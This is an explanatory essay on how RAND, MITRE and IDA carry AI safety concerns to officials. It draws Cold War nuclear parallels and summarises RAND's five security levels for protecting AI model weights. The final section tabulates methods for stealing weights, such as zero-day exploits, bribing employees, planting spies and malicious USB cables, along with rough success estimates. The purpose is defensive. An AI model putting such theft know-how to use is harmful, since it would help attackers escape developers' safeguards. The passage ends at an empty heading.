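# Defense research centers as intermediaries for AI safety ideas: RAND, MITRE, IDA and similar institutes

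## What defense research centers are and how they differ from other think tanks

Defense research centers are private nonprofit organizations that do research for military and security agencies under long-term agreements. The best known in the United States are RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), all founded in the fifteen years after the Second World War. Their staff have advised the government on nuclear deterrence, air defense, cryptology and weapons purchasing. In recent years some of them, especially RAND, have also taken up concerns about advanced AI that began largely among researchers, AI companies and philanthropic funders. The centers have turned these concerns into standards, catalogues, assessments and exercises for officials.

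Four worries recur in discussions of AI safety. Misuse means that someone uses a capable model to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Theft means that someone copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and can then run the model and remove the developer's safeguards. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and misalignment is the usual explanation of how this might happen. Most of the discussion is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks (definitions vary). Security agencies have long employed people to stop weapons programs and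 theft, but far fewer officials are assigned to work on misalignment.

### The federal rule

RAND, MITRE and IDA differ from ordinary think tanks because they run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An outside organization runs an FFRDC under a long-term agreement with a government agency, its sponsor, which pays for most of the work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, defines these centers in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An FFRDC must meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. To do this, its staff get more access than a normal contractor to government employees, facilities and data, including companies' proprietary data. In return, the center must work "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", have no organizational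 conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

Access to classified material also requires a security clearance. According to IDA's *What Are FFRDCs?*, every IDA employee is a US citizen whose job depends on getting and keeping one.

The sponsoring agreement serves as the center's charter. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, it lasts at most five years and can be renewed for up to five years at a time. It must cover the center's mission, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may take work from anyone other than the sponsor. It must also bar the center from competing with companies for federal contracts, except the contract to run an FFRDC. This bar need not apply to the rest of the parent organization, so RAND as a whole has more freedom to compete than the FFRDCs inside it.

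The bar exists because FFRDC staff work very close to government decisions. According to MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), they may help draft policy documents, set out strategy options and advise the board that picks a contractor. Federal policy classes such tasks as "closely associated" with functions that only government employees may perform. An adviser with a product to sell would be poorly suited to them. The same closeness to decisions makes FFRDC staff valuable contacts for someone with an idea about AI policy.

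The sponsor keeps considerable control. Before each renewal, it must review whether it still needs the center, whether other sources could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and controlled its costs. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. Congress typically caps staffing, MITRE notes, and the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) lets only nonprofits run its FFRDCs. These checks work well against commercial conflicts of interest but do much less about a center's incentive to avoid displeasing the agency that funds it.

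An FFRDC needs a federal agency to sponsor it, so a philanthropist cannot found one alone. The agency must show that existing sources cannot do the job, give 90 days' public notice and get approval from its head, according to the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a 2025 plain-language rewrite of the rule that keeps the main duties. Before a defense agency can spend defense appropriations on a new center, it must also report to Congress and wait 60 days. The rewrite applies in the interim while formal rulemaking continues (Hogan Lovells, *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*). As of June 2026, two packages of proposed rules were still to come, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). The number of FFRDCs peaked at 74 in 1969 and is now about 42.

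### RAND, MITRE and IDA

The three organizations in the table run 13 of the 42 centers. Their revenue figures are only roughly comparable. RAND's figure, from its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, includes gifts and investment gains, while those for MITRE and IDA come from Washington Technology's rankings of government contractors, the *2026 Top 100* (2026) and the *2025 Top 100* (2025).

| | RAND | MITRE | IDA |
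|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Army Air Forces project, 1946; nonprofit, 1948 | 1958 | 1956 |
| FFRDCs | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Main sponsors | Office of the Secretary of Defense; Air Force; Army; Homeland Security | Defense; Federal Aviation Administration; Treasury and its tax service; Homeland Security; Health and Human Services; National Institute of Standards and Technology | Office of the Secretary of Defense; National Security Agency; National Science Foundation |
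| Revenue | $556 million (fiscal 2025) | $1.79 billion (2026 ranking) | $271 million (2025 ranking) |
| Staff | Over 1,000 researchers | About 10,000 employees | 1,202 employees (2024) |
| Kind of work | Studies and analysis | Systems engineering | Studies and analysis; cryptology |

According to RAND, its FFRDCs produce only studies and analysis; they do not run laboratories or engineer systems. The most relevant here is the National Defense Research Institute, which works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense intelligence agencies, among others. Jamison (2026) reported in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* that the institute had won a single order worth $452.5 million for research, modeling, simulations and wargaming, under a contract that could reach $985.6 million. That order is larger than RAND's income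 from all contracts and grants in fiscal 2025 ($426 million), though the work presumably runs over several years.

MITRE is an engineering organization and by far the largest of the three. It began with the country's first air defense system, and MITRE (2026) describes its founding purpose as giving agencies objective advice on systems engineering. It publishes a framework of hacker behavior that security teams around the world now use, and a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. According to MITRE (2025), companies and agencies trust FFRDCs with sensitive information because the centers cannot use it to compete with them. MITRE has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the restriction does give them a reason to share information.

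IDA is smaller and closer to its sponsors. Defense work made up about 96 percent of its revenue in the 2025 ranking. Its largest center, with 616 staff in 2024 by IDA's count, studies technologies, weapons systems and their costs for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The second, with 267 staff, does mathematical and computing research on cryptology for the National Security Agency. The third has 44 staff, who IDA reports mainly serve the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so they are closer to civilian AI policy than most of their colleagues. These headcounts predate the 2025 contract cuts.

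### University centers, independent think tanks and British institutes

Many of the organizations that write about AI and national security do not run FFRDCs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019, is part of Georgetown University. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an independent think tank in Washington whose staff often move in and out of government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit, brings technology companies and officials together. Some of their researchers hold clearances from other jobs. But unlike FFRDCs, these organizations have no sponsoring agreement that gives them access to an agency's data, and they don't need an agency head's approval every five years to continue.

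Other think tanks have more freedom to choose their subjects, publish quickly and campaign for particular policies. RAND says it does not campaign in this way. But these think tanks have to raise their money grant by grant from foundations, companies and governments, and no law recognizes a sponsor's need for them.

Britain has no close equivalent of the FFRDC. The Ministry of Defence has its own large research laboratory, and outside advice comes from independent bodies such as the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), which dates from 1831, and the much younger Centre for Long-Term Resilience. RAND also operates in Britain through RAND Europe, a company it controls there.

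### Who pays for RAND's work on AI

On AI, RAND differs less from a think tank like CSET than one would expect from the FFRDC rules. RAND does its best-known work on AGI and the security of model weights outside its FFRDC contracts. It initiates most of this work itself and funds much of it with gifts.

The clearest case is RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which studies what AGI would mean for national security and has run hundreds of crisis games on the subject. The center is "independently initiated" and is funded by RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts (RAND, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*). It belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which also houses the Center for AI, Security, and Technology (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). The Pentagon usually did not ask for RAND's warnings about AGI, though readers may well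 assume that it did.

RAND says it uses gifts and its modest endowment to pay for projects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". This is a sensible use of the money, since agencies seldom commission studies of problems they have not yet noticed. A funder with a new concern would want to buy exactly this kind of project.

The gift-paid reports carry the same name as RAND's other reports and go through the same quality assurance. But a sponsor-paid study starts with an official who has a question and a budget, so at least one reader is waiting for it, and it may be able to use the sponsor's data. A gift-paid study has no guaranteed reader, and it doesn't automatically get the sponsor's data because the regulation ties special access to the center's duties toward its sponsor. It still benefits from RAND's reputation and from RAND colleagues who have spent years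 working for the Joint Staff or the Air Force.

RAND's *About NSRD* describes a division that runs the National Defense Research Institute, an FFRDC, and also takes work outside it for the State Department, allied defense organizations and foundations. Work outside the FFRDC is therefore not always funded by gifts.

Government work is still RAND's largest source of revenue. Contracts and grants brought in about 77 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, and federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American part of that. Contributions came to $96.7 million, or 17 percent of revenue, up from $32.7 million the year before. That increase may not last, because RAND records an unconditional pledge in the year it receives the pledge, even if the money arrives later. The contributions total also covers gifts for all subjects, not only AI.

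RAND also states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, donors can still influence which questions get studied, since RAND writes that its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". A donor could pay for ten studies of AGI, and so increase how much research RAND does on the subject, without influencing their conclusions.

### From concern to decision

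A researcher who fears that a foreign state will steal a frontier model has good reasons to go through an intermediary, an organization that carries ideas to officials who could act on them, instead of writing to the Pentagon directly. An intermediary can have staff with security clearances, and an official who knows from intelligence reports what foreign spies are after cannot discuss it with an outsider without a clearance. A trusted name also helps, because a busy official has no time to check a stranger's reasoning, and RAND has been a familiar source of advice since the 1940s. The large centers can also bring together people who would not otherwise meet, including company staff who would have to admit where their own defenses are weak.

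The research areas that RAND lists for the National Defense Research Institute include threat and risk assessment, intelligence sources and methods, systems acquisition, and readiness. Misaligned AI is not on the list, so an analyst who wants an agency to take it seriously has to present it under one of the listed areas. This requires translation, which means restating a safety concern in the terms an agency already uses for its own duties, such as theft, attack, insider risk or crisis response.

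The risk of a stolen AI model is easy to turn into a question for defense analysts. The analyst asks which attackers might try to steal it, with what resources, and which defenses would stop each of them. The answer becomes a document, perhaps a graded security standard, or an exercise in which participants act as senior officials on the day after the theft. An official reads the document or takes part in the exercise. If all goes well, someone with authority then makes a decision, and a requirement goes into a contract, a regulation or a budget.

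This chain (concern, translation, document or exercise, official, decision) can break at any point. If the original concern is wrong, a respected intermediary spreads the mistake further than it would have gone alone. Translation can lose the most important part of the concern. Misalignment involves no thief or enemy, so an analyst may present it as insider risk, in which a system with legitimate access acts against its owner. That puts monitoring and access controls on the agenda but does little to address how to build a system that would not need guarding. Translation can also add a message nobody intended, as when an agency focused on rivalry with China takes a warning that AI may become extremely powerful as a reason to build it faster.

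The later steps between a report and a decision have more ordinary problems. A report funded by a gift may go unread in government because nobody there ordered it. An official who does read it may lack the authority to act, or may leave when the administration changes. When a decision matches a report's recommendation, it is hard to know whether the report influenced it, because officials seldom name the document that changed their minds and several organizations may have been pressing the same idea at the same time.

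## How Cold War RAND analysts carried ideas about nuclear stability and arms control

Historians can trace much of how RAND's nuclear work in the 1950s reached government policy, because the government has since declassified many of the reports and some of the memos on which presidents acted. RAND analysts argued that bombers must be able to survive a surprise attack and strike back, that nuclear weapons should have locks, and that enemies could agree to limit weapons that make a first strike tempting. The government eventually acted on all three ideas, but RAND had much more influence in some cases than in others.

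### A bomber force that could survive a first strike

The base study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND questions about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the country's nuclear bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, led the team. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared possible bases by their distance from the targets, from good entry points into Soviet defenses, from their own supplies, and from the places where a Soviet attack could start. A base close to the targets saves fuel and tankers, but it is close to Soviet airfields, so it gets little warning and may lose its bombers on the ground. Once the team counted those losses, overseas bases looked much worse than they had on range alone. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United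 States and using overseas bases mainly to refuel them on the way.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues worked under an Air Force contract monitored by the service's development planners. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster results, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). The analysts finished this phase in 1953 and briefed it widely at headquarters and at several commands. By September a headquarters committee had written its own analysis of the study. By the time the full report came out in April 1954, many of the key officials had heard the argument in person. The Air Force accepted much of the argument, including the smaller role for overseas bases.

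In their 1956 report, RAND's analysts turned this finding into a general account of deterrence. They argued that a large force that cannot survive an attack does not deter one, because the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first" and would therefore have a strong reason to try. They thought it pointless to compare the two sides' bombers before a war, because what mattered was how many American bombers could survive a Soviet strike and still reach their targets. They recommended some fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, a faster response to warning, alternate airfields and shelters against missiles, at a total cost of about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. They also conceded that the Soviet Union could protect its own force, so an American first strike might fail too.

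The analysts also harshly criticized official war games. Some organizers assumed how much warning SAC would get and had Soviet bombers fly into American defenses instead of around them. Under these assumptions, SAC survived and struck back, which reassured officials.

RAND does not deserve all the credit for what followed. The 1956 report cites a presidential commission that had already set out the goal in 1948. The Air Defense Command and the Air Force's own operations analysts had also studied SAC's vulnerability. Three years after the briefings, RAND still thought the Air Force was doing too little in every category.

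Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against ballistic missiles arriving with essentially no warning. The forces that eventually met the analysts' standard were missiles in underground silos and, above all, on submarines. The submarines belonged to the Navy, which was not RAND's sponsor. RAND seems to have contributed substantially to the 1953 change of basing, but its contribution to the survivable force of the 1960s is much harder to establish.

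Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", a 1959 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Some officers read it as an attack on overseas bases. In a reply to one general, published in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, Wohlstetter insisted that such bases were "indispensable" and that the article had dealt with only one of their uses.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Bombers that can leave within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground, but keeping them ready means leaving people in charge of loaded aircraft day and night. In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) began keeping part of its force on alert, fully fueled and loaded with nuclear bombs. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons. Stevens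 worked for three decades at Sandia, which engineers the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons.

In an October 1958 memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, RAND analyst Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. He also proposed greater use of sensors that keep a warhead from arming until it detects the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Stevens credits Iklé with drawing national attention to the risk and helping to bring about a screening program for people who handle nuclear weapons. Stevens also thinks the memorandum may contain the first description of what became the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

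Others had seen the danger before Iklé wrote. In early 1957 Donald Quarles, a former Sandia president who was then running the Air Force, became concerned about the safety of new warheads. His concern led to a military board that examined 14 weapon projects and made 18 recommendations within seven weeks. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group went further, concluding that anyone who understood a warhead's circuits and had a little equipment, some time and the intent could set off a full nuclear explosion. The group proposed to rely on guards, but Sandia's engineers also wanted a technical barrier and added sensing switches to the warhead under review. Iklé visited Sandia and looked at this kind of hardware while preparing the study, so he probably learned from the engineers as well as influencing them.

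In June 1960 the Defense Department issued a directive that required "positive measures" against deliberate arming or launching without orders. Stevens connects the directive to Iklé's main concern, but writes that the department based it largely on what the Air Force safety group was already doing.

The lock came from a different engineering problem. Sensors that detect flight are useless in a demolition charge, which soldiers carry into place and leave there. Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented a switch that kept the weapon's arming circuit open until it received a specific series of electrical pulses from outside. In 1960, two of his colleagues described the switch in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who headed the weapons division at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designed nuclear explosives.

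That December Agnew traveled to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons. Its members were already worried about custody, because American law required American control of the weapons and allied aircraft now stood on alert with American bombs attached. Ramey records a closed session in February 1960 that touched on the subject in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. After the trip, the members asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these bombs, according to National Security Archive notes reposted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. Agnew saw that Sandia's coded switch could address this concern.

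The committee's criticism reached President Kennedy soon after his inauguration, and he halted the spread of nuclear weapons to allied forces while officials studied the problem. Many officers disliked the idea of locks on the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and some official studies in 1961 recommended no hardware. The services also objected to the lock's original name, "prescribed action link", and got "prescribed" changed to "permissive".

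In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for the locks: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal and political need for American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to someone who had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least partly, and that nobody could fully achieve the last without more research. The program would cost about $23 million. The codes could be held at any level of command, even by the American custodian beside the weapon, so Kennedy could order the locks without first deciding who would control the codes.

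Neither Kennedy's order nor the declassified version of Wiesner's memo mentions Iklé or RAND. Iklé may still have had some influence, but the evidence for the influence of the laboratories and the committee is stronger. Sandia would probably have had a coded switch by 1960 without Iklé, because its engineers needed one for demolition charges. Without the committee's pressure, the switch might well have stayed in the laboratory for years. Stevens has some reason to favor Sandia and relies on documents and other people's accounts for this episode, but the president's papers also put custody of weapons in Europe at the center of the decision. Iklé's clearest contribution was to make unauthorized detonation a respectable subject for official study and to strengthen the case for screening the people who handled the weapons.

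### Arms control as a way to make both sides safer

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had been on RAND's senior staff, moved to Harvard before publishing most of his work on arms control. In December 1960, his *Meteors, Mischief, and War* warned Air Force readers about wars that might begin with an accident, a false alarm or deliberate mischief by a third party. Part of the remedy was a force that could survive an attack, because a commander who expects to survive can wait and check.

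In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control, which many people at the time equated with disarmament, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit the damage if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Fewer weapons might serve these purposes, but so might better communication, or even an increase in weapons that were hard to destroy. Such cooperation could work with a hostile Soviet Union as long as it shared an interest in avoiding a war that neither side wanted.

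This way of thinking led to a surprising objection to missile defense. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a defense that can stop 200. The defense makes little difference against a full attack, because 800 missiles still get through. But if the side with the defense strikes first and destroys all but 250 of the enemy's missiles, only 50 can get through in retaliation. The defense is most useful to a side that strikes first, so the other side has good reason to fear it and build more missiles. Limiting defenses could therefore make both countries safer.

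Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, made a similar case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin was unconvinced and saw nothing wrong with defending cities. Three months later, under strong pressure to build a missile defense, McNamara announced a limited one. Halperin had joined the Pentagon by then and later helped prepare the American position for the talks with the Soviet Union that began in November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

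The treaty fits the theory closely, but it also has other good explanations. Prominent physicists argued that decoys would defeat the system. Residents of several American cities objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking deployment. An unpopular and expensive program was easier to give up in return for Soviet limits. Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race against American electronics, whether or not they accepted the American theory.

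### How much did the analysts matter?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler makes the fullest case for the analysts' influence in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). He treats the strategists and scientists who developed arms control as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Its members came from RAND, universities and the government's scientific advisory bodies. Adler argues that they developed the theory, that some of their ideas then became policy through American domestic politics, and that contacts between the two countries spread those ideas to Soviet experts and officials.

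Adler attributes the analysts' influence to the fact that no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. Leaders had no experience to draw on, so their expectations depended heavily on theories and models produced by a fairly small group of people. This persuasively explains why officials listened to the analysts, but it is less good at showing that they would have decided differently without them, since the American political process could also have selected experts who suited an already favored policy.

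In *Blind Oracles*, the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that many brilliant thinkers supplied, at best, a rationale for policies that leaders had adopted for political reasons. In his account, RAND's ideas carried little weight with President Eisenhower, and even the Air Force generally ignored its RAND staff in the 1950s, according to a review in Origins. Kuklick also sees RAND's influence declining between 1946 and 1961 as universities set up competing programs, according to a review from the Independent Institute.

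The base study counts against the stronger version of Kuklick's claim, because the chief of staff hurried the work along and headquarters appointed a committee to examine it. The Air Force acted more slowly than RAND wanted, but it did not ignore Wohlstetter. Kuklick's view fits the locks better, because members of Congress and the White House were looking for a solution to a political problem when Agnew brought them a device. The ABM Treaty falls between these two cases. The theory gave negotiators a reason to see mutual vulnerability as a goal, which cost and local protests alone would not have done, but without those pressures the theory might not have prevailed.

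People also argued about who counted as an expert. Solly Zuckerman, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, reserved the word for scientists who knew the practical realities of nuclear weapons. Gregg Herken, who wrote the history *Counsels of War*, called Zuckerman's dismissal of the RAND strategists "stunning" in a letter to The New York Review of Books.

### The missile gap and the case for larger forces

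RAND also helped spread alarm, some of it mistaken. The 1956 report warned that the Soviet Union would have intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961 and had begun series production of long-range bombers. The analysts tried to be careful by using estimates at or below those of Air Force intelligence. But official estimates of the period were often far too high, so even a cautious analyst who started from them could greatly overstate the threat.

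In 1957 a secret panel advising Eisenhower examined the danger to SAC. Its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, had helped to found RAND, and the panel drew on Wohlstetter's work. It urged better protection for the bombers, but it also called for many more missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, fear of a "missile gap" spread quickly, and Kennedy used it in the 1960 campaign. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the United States was ahead.

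Wohlstetter's argument did not depend on a missile gap. The 1956 report explicitly declined to recommend a larger force and said that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was beside the point. But politicians and officers who wanted more weapons could cite the warning about vulnerability and omit the advice about numbers. The argument could justify either 50 protective measures or hundreds of new missiles, and the missiles had more support in Congress.

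Other RAND analysts worked on counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, argued that this would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities in return. McNamara adopted a version of the idea in a speech in June 1962. But every new Soviet missile became another target, and the Air Force used the doctrine to ask for thousands more missiles. McNamara soon backed away from it. Counterforce also conflicted with the stability that Schelling wanted, since an enemy that fears losing its weapons has more reason to fire them early. RAND therefore carried conflicting ideas about nuclear weapons to the government.

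### What helped these ideas travel

RAND's early relationship with the Air Force gave Wohlstetter's team an unusually good audience, because the Air Force alone had requested the study, paid for it and controlled the bases. RAND's work on AGI mostly lacks this advantage, since it is largely self-initiated and no single agency controls the companies that build frontier models.

Access to secret information also mattered. Wohlstetter's team knew where the bombers would be and how long they needed to take off, and Iklé could inspect weapon components that few outsiders had ever seen. RAND still has many people with clearances. But much of the most useful information about AI, such as how a company protects its model weights or what an unreleased model can do, belongs to private companies. A government clearance does not give analysts access to it, so they also need the companies' cooperation.

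RAND analysts could also take their ideas into government by becoming officials themselves, so they no longer had to persuade an official to read a report. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the base study, joined the Pentagon in 1961, as did several RAND economists. McNamara recruited analysts from RAND and similar places to bring more systematic comparison of costs and results to defense decisions, according to Kent's memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*.

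RAND's AI work shares this feature more clearly than the other two. Jason Matheny, for example, became RAND's president in 2022 after working on technology and national security in the Biden White House. But such ties help most when the people in power want to hire the analysts or hear from them. Rowen and colleagues had been making much the same case about SAC since the early 1950s, but several of them gained authority over policy only after a change of president.

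## RAND's security levels for AI model weights

In the 1950s, Wohlstetter's team judged air bases by how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. RAND researchers later applied similar reasoning to AI companies and worked out which attackers could get past a company's defenses and steal its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into five classes and describes a level of security to match each. Gifts to RAND paid for the work.

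A thief with a copy of the weights escapes the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off the thief's access by suspending an account or withdrawing the model. The thief also avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pays only to run the model, which for GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). According to Nevo and colleagues, the only other things a thief needs are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

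Nobody can take back a leaked model. A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed another leak in January 2024.

Theft would also undermine any agreement to slow down. Suppose the leading developers agreed to stop training stronger models until they understood the current ones better. Someone who had stolen the newest weights would not be bound by the agreement and could keep training from the same starting point. Governments that expected this would have less reason to accept a pause. So people who worry mainly about misalignment have a reason to care about theft, even if the stolen model behaves as its developers intended.

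Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need direct access to the files. By contrast, an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

### How the researchers built the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and four more had previously worked at one. The others were government security specialists, security experts from other industries and specialists in insider threats. The interviews gave the researchers a good view of how AI companies work, though many of the interviewees would have to work under any recommended measures.

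*Securing AI Model Weights* first defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). An OC1 attacker is one person with limited skills, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is a team of ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider with much less money but substantial access. OC4 is a state-backed operation with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is an operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of anything public. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

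The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. To include a method, they generally required evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, but they accepted some on expert testimony because states rarely admit to their most effective methods.

For each attack method and class of attacker, *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives one example from each of the nine categories of attack method.

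| Category | Methods | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the access system's code | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
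| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 5 |

For an OC5 attacker, 20 of the 38 methods get the top score. Since one weakness can be enough, a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. Some tools are also cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

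These scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers describe each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about physical attacks, spying and the most capable states. The number of methods that only states can use is also uncertain. It is about a dozen in the summary, eight in a later chapter and nine when counted from the published scores.

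### The five levels

Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number. The researchers placed each defense by finding the weakest attacker class that scores above 1 for the attack method the defense counters. Bribery gets a 1 for OC1 and OC2 but a 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3. The score for getting a spy hired doesn't exceed 1 until OC4, so defenses against that start at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists in repeated consultations with the experts.

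| Level | Attacker it should stop | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few centrally managed copies; software that makes copying hard; background checks; two independent layers of defense |
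| SL4 | Standard state operations | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed.

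Nevo and colleagues offer the lists for comparing security measures with their likely results, and they state that the lists are not a standard or a compliance test. They do not say which models need which level.

### Moving from SL3 to SL4

RAND (2024) published detailed lists for each security level, which give a good idea of what a company at SL3 with one terabyte of model weights would have to change to reach a higher level.

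At SL3, authorized staff reach the weights only through restricted software. One suggested design lets approved researchers run their own code near the weights but limits how much data they can take out, for instance to 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove the whole model, but 50 working together would need 20 months. They would need two months if the useful part of the model were a tenth of the file, which is roughly the assumption RAND's researchers recommend. A company would therefore also need the much tighter limit on total output that RAND's researchers mention, about 1 percent of the weights a year.

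At SL4, the company has to keep the weights in a physically separate setup, with hardware that limits every continuous outgoing connection. RAND suggests a combined limit of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is only around 260 words of plain text a second for all the setup's users together. RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but a company with millions of customers would need a great many. This helps explain why the experts had a "heated debate" over output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

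SL3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of all staff if that is larger, including at least one person with direct experience of state-level hackers. SL4 requires about 100 people, at least ten of them with such experience.

SL4 would slow ordinary work. At SL3, two people already have to approve a change to sensitive code. Under SL4, an engineer who wants to change the code that handles the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to spot a malicious change. The engineer works on a stripped-down computer and leaves all phones and laptops outside the area where the company keeps the weights. New software needs a thorough security review, which RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so much other code. The company would have to secure them with great effort or write its own.

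Some of the requirements depend on suppliers. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can provide the necessary isolation. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there. In 2024 this technology was immature for AI chips and did not protect against physical attacks. Managers would also have to give the security team a veto over product decisions and vet their investors.

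Nevo and colleagues thought companies could complete most of the urgent steps they recommended, such as reducing the number of people with access, within about a year, but suggested that defenses against the most capable attackers might take five years. Moving to SL4 would probably take between one and five years, because it requires new hardware and perhaps a different kind of data center.

Protecting a model's weights from theft could also slow research into whether the model is safe. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to detect misalignment, and much of their popular software gives them full access to the weights. That already breaks the rules at SL3. They could still work on an isolated network, but RAND would limit this kind of access to 50 people.

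### Can any company stop a top-priority state operation?

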